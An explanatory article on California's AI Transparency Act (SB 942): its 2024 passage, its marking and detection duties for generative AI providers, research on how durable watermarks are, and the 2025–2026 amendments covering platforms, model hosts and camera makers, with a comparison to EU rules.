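# California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942): marking and detecting AI-generated media

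## The bill's origin and its passage through the Legislature in 2024

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law that requires providers of generative AI, software that produces new media on request, to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce and to give the public a free tool that reads the marks. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote it as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 law, AB 853, delayed the start and added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers. Two more laws of 30 September 2026, SB 1000 and AB 2713, rewrote most of what providers and platforms must do, so the Act as of December 2026 differs in large part from the bill that legislators debated in 2024.

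The bill grew out of worry about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after fraudsters staged a video conference with fake versions of its chief financial officer and other staff. Both cases come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing that changed the bill most. Committee staff wrote in that analysis that false content "threatens to flood" social media, and in the committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that it "has flooded" social media.

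### Four ways to tell AI-made media apart

In *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), written before the bill's first hearing in April 2024, Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed four methods of identifying AI-made media. They took the list from a Brookings Institution guide by Siddarth Srinivasan and warned that none of the methods is foolproof.

- A watermark is a signal woven into the picture or sound itself, usually one that people cannot perceive. Finding it shows that the file passed through a system that adds that mark. Not finding it shows little, since someone may have removed the mark or used a system that adds none.
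- Signed provenance metadata is a record stored with the file: what device or program made it, when, and what edits followed. A digital signature lets software check who vouched for the record and whether anyone has changed it since. Once the record is gone the method has nothing to offer, and a screenshot is enough to lose it, because the screenshot is a new file.
- A provider can keep a database of everything its system has produced and compare new files against it. A match ties the file to that provider. A miss leaves every other provider open, and the method fails for models that people run on their own computers, where the provider never sees the output.
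- A classifier is a machine-learning model that looks for patterns typical of AI output. It needs no mark and no help from whoever made the file, but it yields a probability, which can be badly wrong. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the committee that one such tool had rated sections of the United States Constitution as very likely AI-generated.

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records appear to users under the name "Content Credentials". By spring 2024, OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from its DALL-E 3 model, and Meta had promised to label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect industry-standard signs that they were AI-generated.

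In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would mark AI-generated audio and visual content and build tools to check whether their own systems had made a given file. The commitment did not cover text. SB 942 was broader when introduced, but its final version was similar in scope to the commitment.

### From a statement of intent to a Senate vote

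Becker introduced the bill on 17 January 2024 as a placeholder. *Senate Bill No. 942* (California Legislature, 2024) was then one sentence stating an intent to create a mechanism "to allow consumers to easily determine whether images, audio, video, or text" came from generative AI.

The bill's first working text followed on 20 March. It borrowed heavily from the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal bill by Senators Schatz and Kennedy, and applied to businesses whose generative AI systems averaged more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Such a business had to put a visible notice on images, text, video and multimedia, and a hidden, machine-readable mark on images, audio, video and multimedia. It had to offer a tool for detecting whether its own system had made a file, including a text file. It also had to register with the state Department of Technology, which would publish a list of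 providers with links to their tools and could charge a fee to cover the cost. Only the Attorney General could sue, for $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

At the Senate Judiciary hearing on 16 April, Oakland Privacy supported the disclosures but opposed the tool and the registry. It argued that detection tools were so poor that the state should not endorse them. That criticism applies more to classifiers than to a tool that looks for a provider's own mark, a distinction Assembly staff drew two months later. Becker conceded that marks were easy to remove and that watermarking would not prevent all abuse, but argued that it would give "a measure of protection against harm". The committee passed the bill 10 to 1.

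The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' costs, sent the bill on with amendments on 16 May. That day's version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) strikes out the registry, the first large provision removed, and the fund for it. The bill still covered AI-generated text and required a visible notice when the full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

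### The industry letter of June 2024

On 11 June four business groups wrote to the chairs of the two Assembly committees that would hear the bill next. The groups were TechNet (a trade association of technology companies), the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice. In their letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), they supported the bill's aim but opposed the way it tried to achieve it.

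The groups wanted federal standards first. President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the Department of Commerce to identify methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and they asked California to let that work proceed. In the meantime, they preferred simple disclosure to compulsory watermarks. They argued that the technology was too young for a mandate, because cropping, resizing or taking a screenshot defeats some watermarks, and researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every method then available and planted false marks in images. The letter describes text watermarking as even harder and still in its infancy. In a floor alert against the 16 May version, TechNet's *Floor Alert CA SB 942 Oppose as amended* (2024), the same groups had said that no program could watermark text and asked for it to be removed from the bill. They also held that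 no company can reliably detect what another company's AI has made, so a legal duty should cover only a company's own output.

Some of these objections did not match the bill as it then stood. The groups were still objecting to the registry almost four weeks after it had been removed. They also asked for changes to the bill's "standards for large online platforms", but SB 942 had none; AB 3211, a companion bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, did. Much of the wording repeats what the coalition had told the Senate in April, which may explain the lag. The complaint about text was also partly wrong, because the hidden mark had never applied to text. The March version required a visible notice on text and a tool that could recognise it. The tool was the real difficulty, because without a hidden mark to detect, a provider would have had to use a database or a classifier.

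### The Assembly privacy committee, 18 June

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 942 as part of a larger plan that would, in theory, solve the problem of authenticating content in three steps. The law would first require a "fake" label on everything that generative AI produces, then a "real" label on everything that cameras and other recorders produce, and finally require social media platforms to display the labels prominently. SB 942 covered the first step. AB 3211 attempted all three and named watermarks as the method. AB 1791, by Assemblymember Weber, addressed the third step and would have required platforms to remove personal provenance data from uploads and leave the rest in place.

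Step one is much less useful without the other two. If only AI output carries a mark, an unmarked photograph may be genuine, may come from a system that didn't mark it, or may have had its mark removed. Marking AI output also doesn't help much against what the Senate analysis, following the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, calls the "liar's dividend." Once people know how good fakes are, a person caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake.

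The staff also acknowledged that watermarks are relatively easy to remove with screenshot tools, file compression or an image editor such as Photoshop. Forging one is simple too. Someone can run a real photograph through an AI system that adds a watermark but changes nothing else, and software will then report the photograph as artificial.

The amended bill partly addressed the removal of marks. A provider could embed a short link to a permanent web page in place of the full details, and could repeat that link many times across an image so that a crop would leave some copies intact. The bill also avoided the word "watermark", leaving providers free to use another method. Staff suggested that an online service could also keep a record of its outputs, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. An ordinary hash changes if the file changes at all, so this would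 catch only exact copies. One clause, removed in August, would have helped against forgery by requiring the hidden mark to state which parts of the content the AI system had created or altered. For a real photograph that had passed through the system unchanged, the mark would have had to state that there were none.

The committee's amendments, all of which Becker accepted, set most of the Act's final structure and terms. They renamed the hidden mark the "latent disclosure" and kept it compulsory. The visible notice became the "manifest disclosure", which a provider now only had to offer users as an option. Staff considered the hidden mark "more important by far", but making the visible notice optional matters to anyone who only looks at a picture, because a person who means to deceive will not choose to add the notice. The amendments also removed "text" from the list of content that needed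 marking but left "other digital content", which staff noted could be read to include text. Finally, they widened the definition of a covered provider from a "business" to a "person" that creates a generative AI system, a change that Becker told the committee closed a loophole.

The amendments made the bill stricter in one respect by requiring a mark to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", rather than permanent or "difficult to remove". Both versions required this only as far as technically feasible.

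The committee also addressed systems that other companies license and modify. Open-source software is meant to be alterable, so a blanket ban on removing the marking function would be hard to reconcile with it. The committee relied on contracts instead. The provider must require licensees to keep the function. If the provider discovers that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 72 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Staff called this a relatively light touch.

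In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit, testified that the technology was already proven and cited OpenAI's adoption of C2PA. TechNet's Dylan Hoffman opposed the bill as printed but said the amendments moved it "in the right direction" because they set a goal for the industry and prescribed less. Hoffman still wanted the definitions to distinguish watermarking from content provenance. The first count was 4 to 0, two short of the six votes the bill needed, so the committee held the roll open for absent members. The final vote was 8 to 0, with Wicks in favor and Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover not voting, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024).

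The June amendments largely met one of the industry's four objections, the one about text. The objection about other companies' content needed no amendment, because the bill had only ever required the detection tool to recognise the provider's own output. The groups had also objected that the technology was immature, and the amendments gave providers flexibility about method but set a tougher standard for removal. The amendments did not grant the groups' request to wait for federal standards, although the bill's new definition of generative AI closely follows the one in Biden's order.

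In *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, published the day after the vote, the Office of Senator Josh Becker still described the bill as requiring both visible and imperceptible labels, despite the visible label's new status.

### July to September: the last changes

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July by 9 votes to 1. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) let city attorneys and county counsels, as well as the Attorney General, sue providers. It also entitled a winning plaintiff to legal costs.

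At that hearing, Tom Kemp, who had helped draft the bill, said that a critic now considered the biggest issues fixed. The critic appears to have been Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist. In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, Kyle replied that the amendments had fixed the problems with text and forced labels but not the problem with detection tools. He argued that the tools would be little help in the cases legislators kept citing, because people who answer robocalls won't record them and upload them to a website, and a worker in a fraudulent video meeting has no file to upload. Even when a file exists, each tool detects only its own provider's content, so a suspicious viewer might have to try five tools, or fifty.

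Kyle is right about live calls, which the bill did not address. But the bill may help with the problem of many separate tools. Since March it had required each tool to have an application programming interface, which lets other software query it, so somebody could build one service that checks a file with every provider's tool at once. Kemp predicted that the requirement would produce "an ecosystem of tools", in a statement that Senator Josh Becker's office published in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*.

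Kyle had also complained that companies would have about four months to comply, because the bill would have taken effect in January 2025. Assembly Appropriations passed the bill 11 to 0 on 15 August with an amendment to delay its start, as Stauss, Davis and Sager (2024) reported in *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update*, and two rounds of amendments followed on 19 and 23 August. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB942 Compare Versions* (2024), sets the start at 1 January 2026. It replaces "other digital content" with images, video, audio and combinations of them, which settled that the bill does not cover text. It gives providers 96 hours to revoke a licence and lets them limit access to the detection tool where there is a demonstrable security risk. It no longer lets district attorneys sue a licensee that keeps using a system after its licence is revoked, as the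 June and July versions did.

| Version (2024) | Text | Visible label | State registry | Who could sue a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | In the statement of intent | None yet | None yet | Nobody yet |
| 20 March | Visible label and detection tool | Compulsory | Yes | Attorney General |
| 16 May | Visible label and detection tool | Compulsory | No | Attorney General |
| 20 June | Not named, but "other digital content" remains | User's option | No | Attorney General |
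| 3 July | Not named, but "other digital content" remains | User's option | No | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels |
| Final text | Outside the marking and detection duties | User's option | No | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels |

On 24 August the four business groups dropped their opposition and became neutral. In TechNet's *SB 942 AI Transparency Act Removing Opposition* (2024), they wrote that the bill would still require significant investment, but that the amendments and the later start date had eased their concerns about feasibility and the integrity of the AI systems.

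The companion bill AB 1791 died in Senate Appropriations on 15 August. AB 3211, the other companion bill, passed the committee 4–2 the same day and went on to the Senate floor, but it faced more resistance than SB 942 throughout. In its review of the session, CCIA called AB 3211 the "more controversial" of the two transparency bills. The Act did not cover marks for real recordings or require platforms to show provenance data until AB 853 amended it in 2025.

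SB 942 met almost no resistance at the end. The Assembly passed it 73 to 0 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 35 to 2 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). When Newsom signed the bill three weeks later, Becker's office listed Oakland Privacy among its supporters and reported no opposition.

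## What the Act signed in September 2024 required

The Act that Newsom signed added sections 22757 to 22757.6 to California's Business and Professions Code. It gave providers of generative AI four main duties: offer a free detection tool, offer users a visible label, embed a hidden mark, and require licensees to keep the marking function. Two laws replaced several of these duties in 2026.

### Who the Act covered

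A "covered provider" was a person or company that created, coded or otherwise produced a generative AI system that had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. Revenue and staff size did not matter, so a free hobby project with enough users was covered, while a company selling expensive video software to ten thousand studios was not. The California Legislature did not specify how long a period the count should cover or whether it should include visitors outside California.

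The Act's definition of a generative AI system included systems that produce text, but, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, its duties applied only to images, video, audio and combinations of them. The maker of a popular text-only chatbot was therefore a covered provider but had nothing to mark. If the chatbot also generated images, the maker had to mark those but not the text beside them.

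There is a technical case for leaving text out. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note that signed metadata works for text only inside formats such as PDF, and that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark. The security threat survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) rates the text version of Google's SynthID watermark as moderately robust, and only for long passages.

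The Act exempted any product, service, website or application that provided "exclusively non-user-generated" video game, television, streaming, film or interactive experiences. A streaming service showing a film with AI-made scenes could rely on this exemption. A game that let players generate their own pictures probably could not, because its content would not be "exclusively" non-user-generated.

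### The detection tool

The tool had to let anyone check for free whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users could upload the file or give a link to it, and other software could query the tool without going through the provider's website.

The detection tool had to report any system provenance data it found. This was information about authenticity, or about the type of device, system or service used, that could not reasonably be tied to a particular user. The tool could not report personal provenance data, which covered personal information and any unique device, system or service information that could reasonably be tied to a particular user. The hidden mark had to contain a unique identifier, which could be either kind of data. If a provider's records linked the identifier to a customer's account, the tool arguably had to read it but not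 report it.

Providers could not collect personal information from people who used the tool, except that they could keep the contact details of someone who sent feedback and agreed to a reply. They could keep an uploaded file only as long as compliance required, and could not keep any personal provenance data found in it. They also had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked and use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve it. The Act did not set a minimum accuracy or a limit on false alarms.

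Providers could restrict access to the tool if there was a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of the generative AI system. Public access carries a risk because an attacker can use a public checker to test whether an attack on the mark has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public. But the exception mentions only the generative system, not the watermark or the tool, so a provider worried about its watermark would have had to argue that marking is part of the system.

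### The visible label and the hidden mark

The Act required providers to give users the option of including a manifest disclosure, a visible or audible label, in content their systems created or altered. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated and be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person.

The latent disclosure, the hidden mark, was compulsory. As far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", it had to convey four items, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

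- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The provider's own tool had to be able to detect the mark. The mark also had to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, but the Act did not name any.

The Act's requirement for a hidden mark covers content "created by" the system, but the list of what the mark must contain and the licence rules also mention content it "altered". Someone who used AI to add a crowd to a real photograph clearly had a right to the visible label. Whether the file also had to carry the hidden mark depends on which wording a court would follow.

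### Three files, one tool

Suppose Company A runs an image generator and its detection tool. A user finds three pictures of a flooded street and uploads each one to the tool.

| File | Tool's result | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's image, as its system produced it | Mark found, with the system, version and date | Company A's system made or altered the file |
| A copy of the same image that has lost its mark | No mark found | Very little |
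| An image from Company B's generator | No Company A mark found | Company A's system may not have made it, but another AI system could have |

A genuine photograph of a flood would give the same result as the two lower rows, so "no mark found" is only weak evidence that a picture is real. In a hypothetical example, a user initially thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-made, Company A makes 20% of the AI images in circulation, and its marks survive 90% of the time. The tool then finds a mark in 18% of AI images. If it never reports a mark in a real photograph, a result of "no mark" lowers the chance that the picture is AI-made from 50% to about 45%.

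The Act did not require Company A to look for anyone else's marks, but its tool had to report any system provenance data it detected. A tool that read C2PA records in general might therefore also show the record in Company B's image.

A general AI detector, or classifier, could flag Company B's image or the unmarked copy, but it gives only a probability and usually cannot identify the source. *SynthID-Image*, a 2025 paper by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls such detectors generally less reliable than marks and treats establishing provenance as a different task. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found a similar difference when it tested Google's Gemini chatbot. Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator after their visible marks were removed, but did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora.

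Even a positive result does not establish whether what a file shows is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it shows in its discussion of C2PA. For example, a photograph of a real flood could carry Company A's mark because somebody sharpened it with Company A's system.

### Licences and penalties

The contract rule for licensees covered only the hidden mark, not the visible label. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled the marking function had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the Act did not require providers to inspect their licensees.

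The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A provider that had no detection tool for 30 days would therefore owe $150,000, and one that had none for a full year would owe $1,825,000. The text does not make clear whether a provider with neither a tool nor a mark would owe twice as much, or whether a thousand unmarked images produced on one day would count as one violation or a thousand. If they counted as a thousand, the provider would owe $5 million for that day.

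Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels could sue. If a licensee kept using a system after losing its licence, these officials could seek a court order and legal fees but not a daily penalty.

### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

Both the label and the hidden mark had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Young and colleagues examined this phrase and concluded that the goal was not technically feasible. They write that novices can easily remove visible marks and that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. Microsoft provides generative AI and co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in how strictly the state reads the phrase. The feasibility qualifier keeps the duty from being impossible, but it leaves unclear whether a provider needed the most durable mark available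 or just a reasonable one.

Most marks that disappear are lost without a deliberate attack. Signed metadata is the most easily lost this way, since screenshots, resizing and re-encoding can all strip or invalidate the record. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and all eight removed the record (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded marked output from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads but commonly stripped the marks afterwards. If a user then downloaded one of those files, the provider's tool could identify it only if a watermark had survived.

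Watermarks last much better, though designs vary a lot. Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 photographic images through 30 common changes, including compression and changes of colour and geometry. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on about one unmarked image in a thousand. SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark offered to partners, remained detectable 99.98% of the time, compared with between about 66% and 91% for seven other designs or versions. With each change at its harshest setting, the figures were 99.72% for SynthID-O and between 54% and 83% for the others. These are Google's results for its own product, but the differences among the others matter as much, because a provider could have chosen any of them.

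*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested only watermarks that anyone can download. On 85 images, every design that passed the basic tests also survived compression, resizing, blur and changes in brightness. But on images cropped to their middle quarter, the decoders for Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal did no better than guessing, while another Meta design, Watermark Anything, still read 96% of its bits correctly. In a tougher series of 35 alterations that included screenshots and meme captions, TrustMark and fingerprinting (matching a code computed from the picture against a database) together identified 69% of the altered copies.

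The Act also required a unique identifier, which is harder to recover exactly than a mark is to detect. After ordinary compression, a design called PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits at the strength that Kazempourradi and colleagues rated best overall. With a 256-bit message, that means about three wrong bits per image, and the whole message could be recovered from only 32% of images. TrustMark, which adds error correction, recovered its message from every image in the same test.

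But error correction can also turn random noise into something that looks like a valid message. TrustMark's detectors reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Checking for an expected message fixes this. If at least 74 of TrustMark's 100 bits must match, an unmarked image should pass less than once in a million tries, and none of the 85 unmarked images did. A provider's public tool won't have a file's identifier in advance, but the provider could reserve part of every message for a fixed code and test for that.

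The Act's link option matters because watermarks can hold little data. TrustMark's usable message is 61 bits, enough for about two billion billion identifiers but only seven letters of ordinary text. It could point to a web page with the provider's name, version and date, but could not hold them all. AudioSeal, the best-scoring audio design in the same benchmark, carries 16 bits, which allows 65,536 possible values, too few to give every recording from a large provider its own identifier.

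Marks hold up less well against deliberate removal. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that it took about four minutes to get a copy of a Sora video without its visible logo. Young and colleagues cite research that removed invisible marks almost perfectly, with little loss of picture or sound quality. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive, which is close to the weaker alternative in the Act's wording. None of these studies measures how often people remove or forge marks outside the laboratory.

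Forgery may do more harm than removal, because a forged mark can produce a wrong result that looks certain. The Microsoft team modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave high-confidence results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. The team advises public tools to consider showing only those results, or at least to separate weaker ones clearly. The 2024 Act did not let tools show only high-confidence results, because it required them to output any system provenance data they detected.

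### The case against the tool duty

Alan Kyle argued in Techdirt that a detection tool is no help during a live robocall or a fake video meeting. Legislators also cited students who made fake nude images of classmates. Kyle replied that neither proving such an image artificial nor labeling it does anything about the harm. A hidden mark might help trace the person responsible, but only where no other evidence did.

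Kyle also thought the duty was unfair to young companies. At least 1,500 generative AI start-ups were then poised to grow, and any that reached a million users would have to build what Kyle called unproven technology. Accuracy would vary by tool and medium, and users would get both false positives and false negatives.

The supporters' answer was a hypothetical from the Assembly's staff, which Techdirt quotes. In it, someone sees a social media video in which President Biden tells people not to vote, uploads it to a provider's tool, and learns which system made it and when. This is a reasonable use for the tool, and it covers a kind of harm missing from Kyle's three cases. But the viewer has to pick the right provider's tool, and the mark has to survive being posted on the platform. The Post's test suggests that metadata alone would not have survived.

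Later evidence on cost favours the supporters, at least for marking. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that watermarking a thousand one-megapixel images with PixelSeal costs about a quarter of a cent in computing time. PixelSeal's licence allows commercial use. The estimate excludes detection, storage and the staff a start-up would need to run a public tool and keep it secure.

Supporters also doubted that companies would mark AI-generated media unless the law required it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, a study of 43 bills and laws, agree that marking probably runs against providers' business interests, since it may discourage people from using their products. Indicator checked more than 200 AI-made images and videos in 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to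 the output of meta.ai, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. David Evan Harris, who helped write the Act, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a good argument for making the hidden mark compulsory, but it doesn't answer Kyle's point about victims who have no file to check.

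## The 2025 amendment: a later start and duties for platforms, model hosts and camera makers

SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed AB 853, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that delayed the start to 2 August 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also put duties on three kinds of business that the original Act did not cover. Large online platforms and sites that offer AI models for download must comply from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices from 1 January 2028. These additions formally completed the three-step plan that Assembly staff had set out in 2024.

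### Why the start moved

When the Assembly passed AB 853 by 58 votes to 2 on 2 June 2025, the bill contained no delay. Senate amendments on 5 September added the new date. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis for the final vote, says the change was meant to align with the European Union's AI Act, whose marking rules were then due to start on 2 August 2026. Staff did not record who had asked for the delay. Becker later described the shared date as unprecedented coordination between the two governments, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

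The delay may have been a concession to industry, but several industry groups still opposed the bill. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) lists the opponents after the September amendments as TechNet, CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) sponsored the bill. Its other supporters were Consumer Reports, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, the Transparency Coalition and Truepic, a company that sells image-authentication technology.

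Supporters of the bill argued that SB 942 relied on viewers to suspect that a picture was AI-generated, find the right tool and upload the file. AB 853, they said, would put information about the picture's origin on the platform where people see it. CITED added that marks from cameras would let the public tell human recordings from synthetic ones.

TechNet and CCIA replied that C2PA and similar groups were still developing their standards, and that adding duties before SB 942 had taken effect was premature. They also complained that the bill did not specify who is liable when somebody later modifies content, or whether a platform is responsible for content embedded from elsewhere. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the state was legislating before the tools for compliance were widely available.

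The final text partly addresses the complaint about immature tools by tying the platform and camera duties to standards already widely adopted. Neither it nor the Legislature's 2026 revision of the platform rules resolves the question about embedded content.

The July 2025 draft was much broader. It covered web browsers and advertising networks, required camera makers to open their secure capture hardware to other companies' apps, and banned software and services designed mainly to remove hidden marks. The missing ban on removal tools matters most, because the Act now regulates the companies that make and carry marks but not anyone who sells a tool for removing them.

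### How far the European rules match

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A large company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). California's penalty for one continuing violation comes to about $1.8 million a year. Other parts of Article 50 require "deployers", the businesses and organisations that use AI systems, to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

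The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission announced on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 50, while others have to prove that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). These 103 include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

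The Code calls for two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It calls for both because no single technique yet meets all four of Article 50's requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that fits the description of signed metadata.

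Signatories also agree to preserve marks in material that users put into their systems, to forbid users from removing metadata, and to give the public a free means of detection. By 2 February 2027 they must have a shared way to send each query to the right detector, so that nobody has to try every provider's tool. This addresses Alan Kyle's complaint about fifty separate tools more directly than California's Act does, since the Act only requires each tool to accept queries from other software.

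The chairs of the working group that wrote the Code's marking rules called them "aligned with CAITA's provisions" in the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). This is fair as far as the core duties go, since both sets of rules require a hidden mark and a free way to check for it. But there are large differences at the edges:

- The EU rules cover text, and California's do not.
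- Article 50 requires only that software can recognise the output as artificial. California also prescribes what the mark must contain, so following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance in California.
- Article 50 places its duties on providers and deployers. California has no general labelling duty for deployers in this Act, but it reaches platforms, model hosts and camera makers.

California and the EU ended up with different start dates for existing systems. On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. It gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to meet the marking rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from that day. California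 had delayed its law by seven months to match the European date, so an image generator that was already popular in both places in July 2026 had to mark its output for California first. The chairs' statement gives 2 August as the European date without mentioning the exception. The EU rule has covered both old and new systems since 2 December 2026.

### What platforms must do from January 2027

A large online platform is a public-facing social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or a stand-alone search engine, that distributes content to people who did not help make it. It must have had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. A messaging service counts as "mass messaging" if a user can send content to more than 100 people at once. Internet access providers and telecommunications services are exempt.

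AB 2713, another Wicks bill, replaced the 2025 wording of the platforms' duties on 30 September 2026, three months before the start date, so no platform has had to follow that wording. Under the new text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must detect whether content carries provenance data. Its interface must then reliably indicate whether that data, or a digital signature, identifies the content as made or substantially altered by generative AI, or as captured by a recording device. Users must be able to see whether provenance data and signatures are present and, where applicable, the name of the AI system or device.

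The platform must also let users inspect the system provenance data by any one of three means:

- displaying it in the platform's own interface
- linking to a website or application that displays it, which a third party may run
- letting users download the provenance data in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content

The platform chooses the means and does not have to keep, display or offer anyone's personal information. The information in its interface must be "clearly and conspicuously" available, but the final text omits the conspicuous label that the July 2025 draft required. A platform might therefore argue that a small icon that opens a panel is enough.

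The amendment bars platforms from "knowingly" stripping system provenance data or a digital signature, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The text does not make clear whether a signed record that breaks during routine compression counts as stripped.

A further clause exempts platforms from any duty towards marks that are neither compliant nor interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. Neither law names a standard, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. A provider's private watermark probably falls outside the duty. SB 1000, signed on the same day, put a similar limit into the definition of provenance data (CalMatters, 2026).

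| | 2025 wording (AB 853) | Wording since September 2026 (AB 2713) |
|---|---|---|
| Data to detect | Embedded in or attached to the content | Also data "otherwise associated with" it |
| What the interface reports | That reliable system provenance data is available | Whether the data or signature identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made |
| Download option | A copy of the content with its data | The data alone, subject to federal copyright law |
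| Ban on stripping | Content uploaded to or distributed on the platform | Also content downloaded from it |
| Personal information | No specific limit | No duty to keep, display or offer it |
| Marks outside common standards | Left out by wording in the separate duties | Left out by one general clause, unless they are interoperable |

The phrase "otherwise associated with" may now require a platform to look up a full record stored elsewhere, even after the file has lost its own metadata, if a watermark points to that record and the record follows a common standard. How far this duty goes will depend on whether the link between the watermark and the record also counts as interoperable.

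AB 2713's platform provisions were originally meant to change the download option. Copyright owners had told Wicks privately that letting users download posts would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The format requirement also guards against forgery by making it harder to move a genuine record onto a different picture. The Recording Industry Association, which had opposed AB 853, supported AB 2713, as did the Motion Picture Association. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 78 to 0.

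The committee's April 2026 amendments extended the ban to downloads. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a supporter, argued that the 2025 ban left a gap because it did not cover the copies users download. This gap is important to close because a file moved from one platform to another would otherwise arrive with nothing to detect.

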